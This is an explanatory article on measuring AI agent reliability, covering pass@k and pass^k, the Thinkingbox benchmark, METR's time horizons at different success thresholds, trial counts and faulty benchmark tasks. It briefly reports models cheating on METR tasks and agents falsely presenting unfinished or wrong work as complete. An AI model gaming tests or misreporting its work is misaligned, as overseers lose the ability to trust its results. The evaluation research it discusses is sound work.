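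Extra attempts give a finer estimate even when *k* is small. *OpenGameEval* (2026), a test of agents that program inside a game engine, runs each task 16 times to estimate the chance that an agent succeeds in all five of five attempts, which it calls all@5. An agent that succeeds in 15 of the 16 runs scores 69% on that task. With only five runs, it would score either 0% or 100%.

These measures are reliable only if testers count every attempt. Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026), who adapted τ-bench into Japanese as *J-tau*, found that the original's scoring software treated empty or malformed replies as technical faults. It retried them up to three times and then left the attempt out of the results. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, ended half of its airline attempts with empty replies and still scored 93.3%. Its score fell to 28.7% when the researchers counted such replies as failures.

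They also found that about 10% of the shop and airline tasks were invalid. In some, the customer's instructions didn't specify which of several payment cards to use, so the agent had to guess the one in the reference solution. Such tasks especially lower pass^k. With two cards, an otherwise perfect agent that picked at random would have a pass^8 of 0.4% on the task.

### Why the average success rate isn't enough

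The three sets of tasks below all have a pass@1 of 50%.

| Tasks in the set | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has a 50% chance | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| A third always succeed, a third never do, a third have a 50% chance | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| Half always succeed, half never do | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the first set, almost every task succeeds if retried enough, but none succeeds reliably. In the last, retrying a failed task never helps, but a user who has seen a task succeed once can rely on it. Estimating pass^8 from the average alone gives 0.5⁸, or 0.4%, for all three sets, which is far too low for the second and third.

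Pass^k can't be calculated from the average success rate alone, because raising each task's success rate to the power *k* and then averaging is not the same as raising the average to the power *k*. A task that always succeeds contributes its full share to pass^k however large *k* gets, but the average success rate doesn't show how many such tasks there are. For any set of tasks, pass^k lies between the average success rate raised to the power *k* and the average success rate itself. Pass@k lies between the average success rate and the value it would have if every task were equally hard.

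GPT-4o's results on the shop tasks show how large the mistake can be. Raising its 61% average to the eighth power gives 2%, but the measured pass^8 was close to 25%. To score that well, the model must have been reliable on a fair number of the tasks.

The 2% does measure the chance that GPT-4o correctly serves all of eight different customers, each with a task drawn at random from the set. That chance is the average success rate raised to the eighth power. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes pass^k as a pessimistic bound on what a model can do, which is fair for repeats of one task. But pass^k is much too optimistic for a manager who wants to know whether the agent will get through a morning's varied requests without an error.

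### Thinkingbox

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), at Microsoft and four universities, give the most detailed recent comparison of the three measures in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. They built a test environment called Thinkingbox, with 507 tasks from five imaginary businesses: an online shop, a hotel-booking firm, a car insurer, a bank's internal IT desk and a consultancy's IT and staff-support desk. They based the tasks on confidential business cases but invented all the people and records.

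Each attempt begins with a fixed opening request and a fresh copy of the company's databases. The agent gets tools for reading and changing records and a policy manual of roughly 900 to 3,700 words. A language model plays the customer or employee and gives further facts only when the agent asks for them, in at most ten follow-up messages. At the end, software compares the databases with the one correct final state. A missing change, a wrong value or an extra change counts as failure. Thirty tasks also have a requirement for the agent's last message, such as not revealing confidential information about a hotel.

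In one failed attempt, a bank employee with read-only access to an administration panel asked for permission to edit. The agent looked up his role and tried to grant it, but the tool returned an error because he already had access to the panel, and the agent didn't recover. On average, about 80% of failures were cases in which an agent didn't recover from an error or an unsuccessful search.

The researchers made 20 attempts at every task, or 10,140 for each model. These are the results for four of the 18 models in their comparison:

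| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20, as published | Tasks solved 20 times out of 20 | Tasks never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 22.0% | 82 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 46.9% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% | 68 | 31 |

Claude Opus 5 is best on a single attempt, with GPT-6 Astra third of the four and Kimi-K3 last. If one success in 20 attempts is enough, Kimi-K3 ranks first among all 18 models, Opus 5 ninth and Astra eleventh. If the model has to succeed every time, Opus 5 and Astra are the top two of the 18, and Kimi-K3 is again last of the four.

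Astra and Kimi-K3 are the most instructive pair because their pass@1 scores differ by less than one point, well within the margin of error. Astra's results varied on 129 of the 507 tasks, and it solved the other 378 either every time or never. Kimi-K3's results varied on 408. A randomly chosen successful attempt by Astra has a 78% chance of coming from a task it solved all 20 times. For Kimi-K3 the chance is 23%. A company that tries Astra on its own tasks can therefore learn a lot from a few runs, but an early success with Kimi-K3 is much weaker evidence that the next attempt will succeed.

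Kimi-K3 may still be the better choice for a company that can check results cheaply and retry failed tasks from a clean copy of its records. It failed all 20 attempts on only 31 tasks, while Astra did so on 147. With a reliable checker, Kimi-K3 could eventually complete at least 116 more tasks than Astra.

The published pass^20 figures need a correction, though it doesn't change the order of these four. Li and colleagues say they used the shortcut, raising each task's observed success rate to the twentieth power. They chose it because the unbiased estimator gives zero to any task with fewer than *k* successes, so it can't distinguish between weak models on hard tasks. But when *k* equals the number of attempts, the shortcut inflates the scores of tasks that just miss a perfect record. A task with 19 successes in 20 attempts gets 35.8% from the shortcut and zero from the estimator.

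If only tasks solved in all 20 attempts count, Astra scores 45.6%, GPT-5.6-sol 16.2% and Kimi-K3 13.4%. Opus 5 scores 47.5%, which matches the published figure, so the researchers probably computed that entry without the shortcut. By this count, Opus 5 leads Astra by about 2 points instead of 0.6. Neither gap is large enough to show which of the two is more dependable, but both models lead GPT-5.6-sol and Kimi-K3 by far too much for noise to explain.

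Even the strict figures are averages over different kinds of work. Opus 5 succeeded in 81% of attempts at the shop's tasks and 50% of attempts at the hotel-booking firm's. Kimi-K3 succeeded in 82% at the shop and 41% at the bank. A hotel chain would learn more from the hotel-booking results than from any overall score.

### Longer tasks

The gap between pass@k and pass^k also depends on the length of the task. Suppose a long task consists of four short ones that must all succeed. An agent with a 95% success rate on each short task has an 81% chance of completing the long one. Its pass@3 falls only from almost 100% on a short task to 99% on the long one, while its pass^3 falls from 86% to 54%.

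For a weak agent, the gap between pass@k and pass^k can shrink as tasks get longer. If the agent succeeds on 30% of short tasks, its pass@3 is 66% and its pass^3 is 3%. On the long task its success rate is below 1%, so both measures are close to zero, and its results are more consistent only because it fails nearly every time. The gap is widest when the success rate is near 50%, so it grows with length for strong agents.

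An early mistake can mislead an agent for the rest of its run, which makes long tasks harder than this multiplication implies. Longer tasks also don't always have many more steps. Longer programming jobs tend to involve more steps that depend on one another, but extracting data from a long document may need few extra steps even if it takes a person an hour.

### What repeated attempts leave out

Both measures come from repeating a task under nearly the same conditions. In τ-bench the customer's instructions and the database are identical each time, and only the wording of the conversation varies. Thinkingbox repeats the opening request word for word, though the simulated customer's later replies differ a little. A shop therefore can't use a pass^20 of 100% on a refund task to predict what will happen when customers phrase the same request in 20 different ways.

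The simulated customers are also easier to deal with than many real ones. Those in Thinkingbox stay cooperative and are instructed not to change their goal or invent facts. *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) gave simulated customers different personalities and reports success rates on the same task of 50% with some and 100% with others. Its customer-support experiment had only 19 conversations across five tasks, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. Still, it illustrates how a dependable agent could become undependable when the customer changes, even though its published pass^k stays the same. Testers could cover this by changing the wording or the customer at each attempt, but they would need to say so, because the resulting figure would measure something broader.

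Pass@k has a further problem when an agent acts on live systems. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) notes that the measure was designed for code, where a failed attempt leaves the problem unchanged. On a benchmark that never changes, it argues, pass@k equals the success rate of a program that stores one successful run and replays it blindly. Such a program would fail if a button moved. Failures on a live system may also be irreversible, unlike failures in a test, after which the tester can restore the database. For example, a hotel can't restore a guest's cancelled booking if somebody else has taken the room.

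Neither measure reflects how bad a failure is. An agent that gives up and one that refunds the wrong customer both score zero. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models and found that 43% left at least one unintended extra change in the records. In 81% of the failures, the agent used a tool that changes records and then ended the conversation as if the work were complete. Relying on retries would be risky here, because a person watching the conversation would often see no reason to retry.

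An attempt can also pass despite a serious fault. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could return an order without the customer's explicit consent, against the shop's policy, and still pass in τ-bench. For 477 of Thinkingbox's tasks, the checker doesn't evaluate the agent's final message to the customer, so an agent could issue the correct refund, tell the customer it had refused to, and pass 20 times out of 20.

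When a checker gives partial marks, someone must also decide what score counts as a pass. *Claw-Eval* (2026) scores each attempt on a scale and counts 0.75 or more as a pass. Its ranking of models by pass^3 hardly changes if the pass mark moves to 0.70 or 0.80, but at 0.90 about one in eight pairs of models changes order. A claim that an agent succeeds "every time" therefore depends on both the pass mark and the number of attempts that have to reach it.

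## How the choice of 50%, 80% or 99% changes the length of task a system can do

METR publishes two time horizons, the lengths of task (in human working time) that an AI system can complete at success rates of 50% and 80%. Most claims about what AI systems can do don't state a success rate. The two horizons can be far apart. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, METR's original estimates were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%.

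### From human times to a time horizon

METR first needs to know how long each task takes a person. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks and times them, generally giving them the same instructions and tools as the agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so successes in one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. If there are no usable times, METR uses an estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a re-analysis by two Berkeley statisticians, reports that METR did this for 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite it introduced in January 2026.

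Next, an agent attempts every task several times, usually six to eight. Software marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and people review the ones that look like cheating. METR then fits a curve that predicts the success rate from the task's length in human time, *t*:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of *t*, so going from one minute to two changes the odds of success by the same factor as going from one hour to two. The first fitted number, *h*, is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%. The second, *b*, is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a slope of 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success, so odds of 4 to 1 (an 80% success rate) become 2 to 1 (67%).

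Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate *p*:

horizon at *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*b*)

METR's two figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet imply a slope of 1.012, which gives

- at 50%, 59 × 1 = 59 minutes
- at 80%, 59 × (1/4)^(1/1.012) = 15 minutes
- at 99%, 59 × (1/99)^(1/1.012) = 0.63 minutes, or 38 seconds.

METR doesn't publish the last figure, which is an extrapolation. But the same curve could support both the claim that Claude 3.7 Sonnet can do hour-long programming tasks and the claim that it can't be trusted with more than half a minute's work.

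These lengths are how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people were new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. Somebody who already knew the project might need much less time.

### Half the tasks or half the attempts

A 50% horizon of two hours could mean that an agent always succeeds at half of all two-hour tasks, or that it has an even chance on each attempt at every one of them. METR says the truth is somewhere in between. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This is similar to the mixed set of tasks above, which had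 a pass@8 of 67% and a pass^8 of 33%.

Nguyen and Fithian found, across 26 models, that when a model attempted the same task several times, all the attempts ended the same way in 83% of cases. They would have expected about 60% if each attempt were independent and success depended only on the model and the task's length. Much of the apparent unreliability at a given length therefore comes from differences between tasks.

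To have a 99% horizon of ten minutes, an agent must be consistent and have almost no gaps in what it can do. If 2% of ten-minute tasks involve reading a kind of chart that the agent can't interpret, its 99% horizon is below ten minutes, even if it never makes a mistake on the other 98%.

### Ord's half-life model

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He suggested that a long task is a chain of smaller ones and that failing any of them sinks the whole. If the risk of failure is the same for every minute of human working time, success decays exponentially, as a radioactive substance does, and the 50% horizon is the half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds at 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. In general,

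success rate = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

horizon at *p* = *h* × log₂(1/*p*)

This model has no slope to estimate, so the 80% horizon is always 32% of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is always 1.45% of it.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Ord's formula gives a task length of 19 minutes at 80% and 51 seconds at 99%, while the logistic curve gives 15 minutes at 80% and 38 seconds at 99%. The two agree much less about long tasks. For an eight-hour task, the logistic curve predicts a success rate of 11% and Ord's model predicts 0.35%, so a researcher who sets the threshold at 1% would conclude that the system can do the task if they used the logistic curve, but not if they used Ord's model.

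Ord said it was unknown whether his model would hold for other tasks. His model fits some later AI systems much less well. The GPT-5 figures below are METR's, as reported by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, and those for Claude Opus 4.6 come from an analysis Alexander Barry did for METR in March 2026. The 99% figures and Ord's columns are calculated from the formulas above.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99%, logistic | 80%, Ord | 99%, Ord |
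|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 38 s | 19 min | 51 s |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 29 s | 44 min | 2 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | about 70 min | 19 s | 3 h 51 min | 10 min |

For Opus 4.6, Ord's 80% horizon is more than three times as long as METR's, and at 99% the two formulas differ by a factor of about thirty.

Barry also tried a Weibull curve, which adds one parameter to Ord's model so that the risk of failure per minute can rise or fall with task length. It predicted results on unseen tasks about as well as METR's usual curve. After a correction for errors in the human times, it gave Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 6 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 14 minutes. With a constant risk, the 80% horizon would have been 2 hours 12 minutes, so the risk per minute seems to fall as tasks get longer.

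Differences between tasks could produce this even if Ord is right about each task separately. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten minutes on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half. On two-hour tasks, it fails nearly all of the first group, and making the tasks a little longer causes only a few more failures in the second. The thirds in GPT-5's results fit this explanation. Ord's formula is still useful when only a 50% horizon is available, but for recent models it will probably overestimate the horizons at high success rates.

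### Why METR uses 50%

At a success rate of 50%, the slope drops out of the formula, so an error in the slope doesn't directly affect the estimated task length. Small errors in the success rate also change the estimate less at 50% than at 99%. With a slope of 1, a task has to become 4% longer for the success rate to fall from 50% to 49%, but twice as long for it to fall from 99% to 98%.

METR gives practical reasons for not publishing a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and hard to time people on. Results would also depend heavily on the choice of method and on any broken tasks. Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's original study, explained the effect of broken tasks in a January 2026 post for METR. If 2% of the tasks are broken or unfair, no model can score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon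 comes out as zero.

Kwa also warned that the 80% horizon isn't an independent estimate. METR fits only two numbers per model, so results on tasks the model rarely completes affect where the curve crosses 80%. A model that gets better at tasks it used to complete 20% of the time can get a shorter 80% horizon. He described the 80% figure as "kind of an afterthought" and recommended a more flexible curve to anyone with enough tasks to fit one.

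Barry shows that results on short tasks can change the estimated horizons for longer ones. He altered Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This strictly improved its record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. In the unaltered results, Opus 4.6 sometimes fails very easy tasks, and the logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower. A shallow curve drops below 80% at short task lengths but stays above 50% for much longer tasks.

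Errors in the human times have a similar effect. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. If a task recorded as ten minutes really takes forty, an agent that fails it appears to have failed an easy task. He thinks correcting for these errors would raise 80% horizons by perhaps 20%, though he can't rule out anything from no change to a 50% increase.

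All of this matters far more at 99%. In the logistic model,

horizon at 99% = *h* × (80% horizon / *h*)^3.3

so for a given 50% horizon, an 80% horizon that is wrong by a factor of two makes the 99% horizon wrong by a factor of ten. Barry found that reasonable alternative curves raised recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100% and lowered their 50% horizons by up to 35%. One alternative gives every model the same slope, and it predicted unseen results better than any other curve he tried. By my reader's arithmetic it would be tempting to call the change small: Opus 4.6's 50% horizon drops to a little over 8 hours and its 80% horizon rises to around 95 minutes. But the implied 99% horizon goes from 19 seconds to about two minutes.

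Kwa also cautions that some tasks are so sensitive to errors, and so hard to check, that handing them to an AI is worthwhile only at a success rate of 98% or more. A 50% horizon of several hours therefore doesn't mean that people can delegate every shorter task. People with these error-sensitive tasks have the greatest need for a horizon at a high success rate, but METR's data can't provide one.

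### The flat stretch between two and thirty minutes

METR fits its curve on the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption. They estimated how difficult each task was for the 26 models and fitted a flexible curve to the relation between difficulty and human time. Difficulty rose fairly steadily over most of the range but hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

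Where an agent's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, a small change in the threshold can greatly change its horizon. For example, if an agent succeeds at 78% of two-minute tasks and 72% of thirty-minute tasks, its horizon is under two minutes at an 80% threshold and over half an hour at a 70% threshold.

Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted unseen results better than a shared-slope version of METR's method on all 12 of their measures, some of which specifically tested the 50% and 80% horizons. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, largely from the GPT-4 period. The two methods produce nearly the same curves for the strongest models, so the re-analysis doesn't overturn those models' horizons.

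Nguyen and Fithian also calculated a general ability score for each model that doesn't depend on how long tasks take humans. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how fast ability has grown, even where its figures in minutes are inaccurate.

### The November 2026 update

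By spring 2026, METR's tasks, none longer than 30 hours, were too short to measure the best models well. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if attempts that involved cheating were discarded, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. The choice of how to count cheating changed the result by more than switching from 50% to 80% did for any model in the table above.

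On 20 November METR published results from a new suite with longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the length of task the best models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, and that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates.

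Faisal's article doesn't give the success rate for those week-long tasks, so the table is based on METR's usual 50% and a 40-hour working week. The horizons at higher success rates depend on the slope, so the table uses three slopes from the models above. It also shows how long each horizon would take to reach 40 hours if it kept doubling every 3.6 months.

| Slope | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Wait for a week at 80% | Wait for a week at 99% |
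|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's | 10 h | 24 min | 7 months | 2 years |
| 0.84, from the shared-slope fit | 7.6 h | 10 min | 9 months | 2 years 4 months |
| 0.6, Opus 4.6's own | 3.9 h | 1 min | 1 year | 3 years 4 months |

On these assumptions, "a week's worth of human work" shrinks to between half a working day and a little over one working day at an 80% success rate. That is well below the benchmark-based estimate of 26.7 hours that Naam compared with OpenAI's in-house results at the same threshold. If the lower range is right, the gap he found for the best models is still large, but closer to 20-fold to 50-fold than 133-fold.

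The new tests also include work that software can't mark. METR asked models to design AI evaluations for its own research. Its staff judged none of the designs good enough to use, though they rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". A time horizon measured on automatically marked tasks is weak evidence of how well a model can do such work, whichever threshold is used.

### Whether parallel trends make the threshold unimportant

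METR argues that because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, horizons at higher success rates probably follow a similar trend. If so, someone tracking how fast AI is improving can use whichever threshold is easiest to measure.

If the slope stays the same from one model to the next, every horizon is a fixed fraction of *h*, so when *h* doubles, they all double. The growth rate is also the most robust part of METR's results. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, although a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The choice of tasks has a larger effect on the growth rate. When METR (2026) changed task suites in January, its estimate of the doubling time since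 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

It is harder to establish whether the slope stays the same. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew twelvefold and the 80% horizon less than fivefold, while the implied 99% horizon halved. These figures don't establish that the newer model is worse at half-minute tasks, because the two sets come from different task suites and the 99% figures are extrapolations. With a shared slope, all three horizons would have grown by the same factor by assumption. The shared-slope curve's success on unseen tasks is some evidence for METR's view, but the data include too few short, dependable tasks to test what happens at 99%.

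Even if the 50% and 99% horizons grow at the same rate, the 99% horizon remains much shorter. With a slope of 1, it is always 1/99 as long. At the current pace, it reaches any given task length about two years after the 50% horizon does. If an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours today, a manager who needs 99% success can give it tasks of about 24 minutes.

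## How many trials it takes to show a success rate

An agent that succeeds in eight of ten attempts has an observed success rate of 80%, but its true rate, the share it would achieve over unlimited attempts under the same conditions, could be much lower. An agent with a true rate of 50% gets eight or more successes in ten attempts about 5.5% of the time. By convention, a result shows that the true rate exceeds a threshold "at 95% confidence" only if an agent exactly at the threshold would do at least that well less than 5% of the time. So eight successes in ten don't quite show that the agent succeeds more than half the time, let alone 80% of the time.

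### A run without failures

The calculation is easiest when the agent never fails. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of *n* straight successes is *p*ⁿ, so *n* straight successes support a rate above *p* at 95% confidence when

*p*ⁿ < 0.05, or *n* > ln 0.05 / ln *p*

A threshold of 80% takes 14 successes in a row, because 0.8¹⁴ is 4.4%, while 0.8¹³ is 5.5%, just above the 5% cutoff. For a high threshold *p*, the required number of trials *n* is close to 3/(1 − *p*), so each extra nine in the threshold requires about ten times as many trials.

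Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study of self-driving cars, also give the formula for a test with up to *k* failures:

confidence = 1 − Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *p*ⁿ⁻ⁱ × (1 − *p*)ⁱ, summed over *i* from 0 to *k*

Setting the confidence to at least 95% gives the following numbers of attempts.

| Threshold | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
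| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

An agent with one failure in 473 attempts has an observed rate of 99.8%, and that is only just enough to show 99%.

Testers have to set the number of attempts in advance. If they restart the count after every failure, an agent with a true rate of exactly 80% will produce 14 straight successes after about 109 attempts on average. Even an agent with a true rate of 99.5% has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 attempts without a failure, so failing that test doesn't show that an agent's true rate is below 99%.

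### Twenty attempts at one task

The table assumes that each attempt is drawn independently from the work the claim covers. Twenty successes in twenty attempts at one refund task support a success rate above 86% on that task, but they are weak evidence about other refunds.

NIST's *New Report*, which the US standards agency published in February 2026, separates benchmark accuracy, the success rate on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, the rate on the wider population of similar questions. More attempts at the same tasks give a better estimate of the first. The second also depends on which tasks happened to be in the test. For *T* tasks with *m* attempts at each,

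variance of the average = *B*/*T* + *W*/(*T* × *m*)

where *B* is the variance of the success rates between tasks and *W* is the average variance between attempts at the same task. Extra attempts shrink only the second term.

In the mixed set from the discussion of pass^k, the agent always succeeds at a third of tasks, never succeeds at another third and has an even chance on the rest. A tester with 300 attempts could try 300 tasks once each, which gives a standard error (the typical size of the error) of 2.9 percentage points. Trying 15 tasks 20 times each gives a standard error of 10.7 points, no better than trying 22 tasks once each.

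Testers can handle this by resampling whole tasks, a form of bootstrapping. They draw tasks at random from their list, with replacement, until they have as many as they started with, keeping all the attempts at each drawn task together. Then they recalculate the score, repeat this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If tasks come in related groups, such as several questions about one document, testers should resample the groups instead. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that accounting for such groups can more than triple the standard error.

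METR uses bootstrapping to calculate confidence intervals for its time horizons. It estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

Bootstrapping can't show how uncertain a success rate is when an agent hasn't failed at all, because every resample then scores 100%. In that case it is safest to count tasks instead of attempts. If an agent succeeds in all 300 attempts at 15 tasks, counting tasks supports a rate above 82% on new tasks of the same kind, while counting attempts would wrongly suggest 99%. This is why Kwa, in a note for METR, calls for about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths to measure a 99% horizon. Without that variety, testers could miss the kind of task that the agent would fail in real use.

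### How much a score changes from run to run

Many published scores come from a single run, with one attempt at each task in a benchmark. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured how much such scores vary on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from GitHub with automated tests that check the solutions. They combined three models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all.

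Across ten identical runs, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination of model and scaffold. One model, DeepSWE-preview, averaged 31.4% on the simpler scaffold, but its individual runs ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%. If a developer runs each version once and finds a two-point improvement, the difference may therefore be due to chance.

Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model's output repeatable, didn't remove the variation, and it cut DeepSWE-preview's average to 20.4%. Small numerical differences in how the hardware processes a request can still change a word, and every later word depends on it. In one pair of attempts at temperature zero, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens, then "Let me search" in one attempt and "Let me check" in the other. In the first attempt, the model searched a single file and put its repair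 in the wrong place, while in the second it searched the whole directory and succeeded.

The paper also calculates how many runs of each agent a tester needs to detect a real difference Δ four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level:

*n* ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × *σ* / Δ)²

Here *σ* is the standard deviation between runs, and its median was 1.5 points. At that median, it takes two runs of each agent to show a five-point difference, nine to show a two-point difference, and 36 to show a one-point difference.

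These figures account for chance variation between attempts, but not for the choice of tasks. DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% on the other scaffold, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. Averaging ten runs reduces the standard error to about 0.5 points for these 500 problems. But if the 500 are a random sample of a larger population, the standard error of the average as an estimate for that population is 2.1 points after one run and 1.6 after ten. Developers comparing two versions of an agent on the same benchmark should therefore do more runs, while a buyer who wants to know how an agent will do on unfamiliar software would gain more from new tasks.

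### Faulty tasks set a ceiling

More trials can't help if the checker rejects correct work. Kwa's note for METR warns that even a perfect agent scores only about 98% if 2% of the tasks are broken. In a test of 299 tasks drawn from such a benchmark, that agent has a 0.24% chance of finishing without a recorded failure. Even if one task in a thousand is faulty, a perfect agent fails the 299-task test about a quarter of the time.

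Real benchmarks can be much worse than that. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) audited the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. In one airline task, a customer complains about a delayed flight but doesn't want to change or cancel the booking. The airline's policy allows compensation only after a change or cancellation, yet the answer key required the agent to issue a $150 certificate. Other keys accepted only one of several valid outcomes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks.

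Cuadron and colleagues estimated that the errors capped airline scores at roughly 70%, and they published a corrected version. GPT-5 rose from 45.3% on the original airline tasks to 78.9% on the corrected ones, Claude Sonnet 4 from 51.3% to 72.1%, and the open model Qwen3-Thinking from 49.3% to 58.5%. GPT-5 therefore moved from last of the three to first, though the original order meant little because a six-point gap is within the noise on 50 tasks. Part of the rise in scores may come from clearer requests, since the researchers also rewrote vague instructions.

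Rabanser and colleagues dropped the faulty tasks instead of correcting them. On the paper's online dashboard, the best score is 58.8% on all 50 tasks and 83.1% on the 26 clean ones. Dropping tasks raises the highest achievable score, but a perfect result on 26 tasks can show at most that the success rate is above 89%. Neither version of the benchmark has enough tasks to show a 99% success rate.

Auditors also disagree about what counts as a fault. Yano and colleagues judged about 10% of the shop and airline tasks invalid, which is fewer tasks than the 24 that Rabanser and colleagues excluded from the airline set alone. Maintainers miss errors too. *SALUS* (2026) describes a manual review of 200 random tasks from BIRD, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries. The reviewers found errors in 68, and at least 47 of those remained after BIRD's maintainers had reviewed and updated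 the benchmark themselves. The zero-failure calculation also applies to audits. To show that fewer than 1% of a benchmark's tasks are faulty, auditors would have to check 299 at random and find no faults.

### Failures too rare to test for

Engineers faced an extreme version of this problem decades ago with software for aircraft and other critical systems. A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. If failures occur at a constant rate *λ*, the chance of *t* hours without one is e^(−*λt*), so showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below *λ* takes about 3/*λ* hours without a failure. For one failure per billion hours, that is three billion hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

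Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, the first failure would appear after more than a million years of running one copy, or 114 years of running 10,000 copies at once.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after *t*₀ hours without a failure. Their answer is

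chance of surviving another *t* hours = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is only 50%, and the chance of a billion more is about one in a million.

Repairing faults as they appear doesn't solve this problem, because testing finds the frequent faults first and leaves the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the repair records of six programs and found that the last necessary repair alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing. They make one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run much faster than real time. Agents fit this exception poorly, because an attempt may take minutes or hours and costs money. At two dollars an attempt,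 the 2,995 attempts needed to show a 99.9% success rate cost about $6,000, but showing a failure rate below one in a billion would cost about $6 billion.

For self-driving cars, Kalra and Paddock treated each mile as an attempt. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles when the study was published.

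### Evidence other than testing

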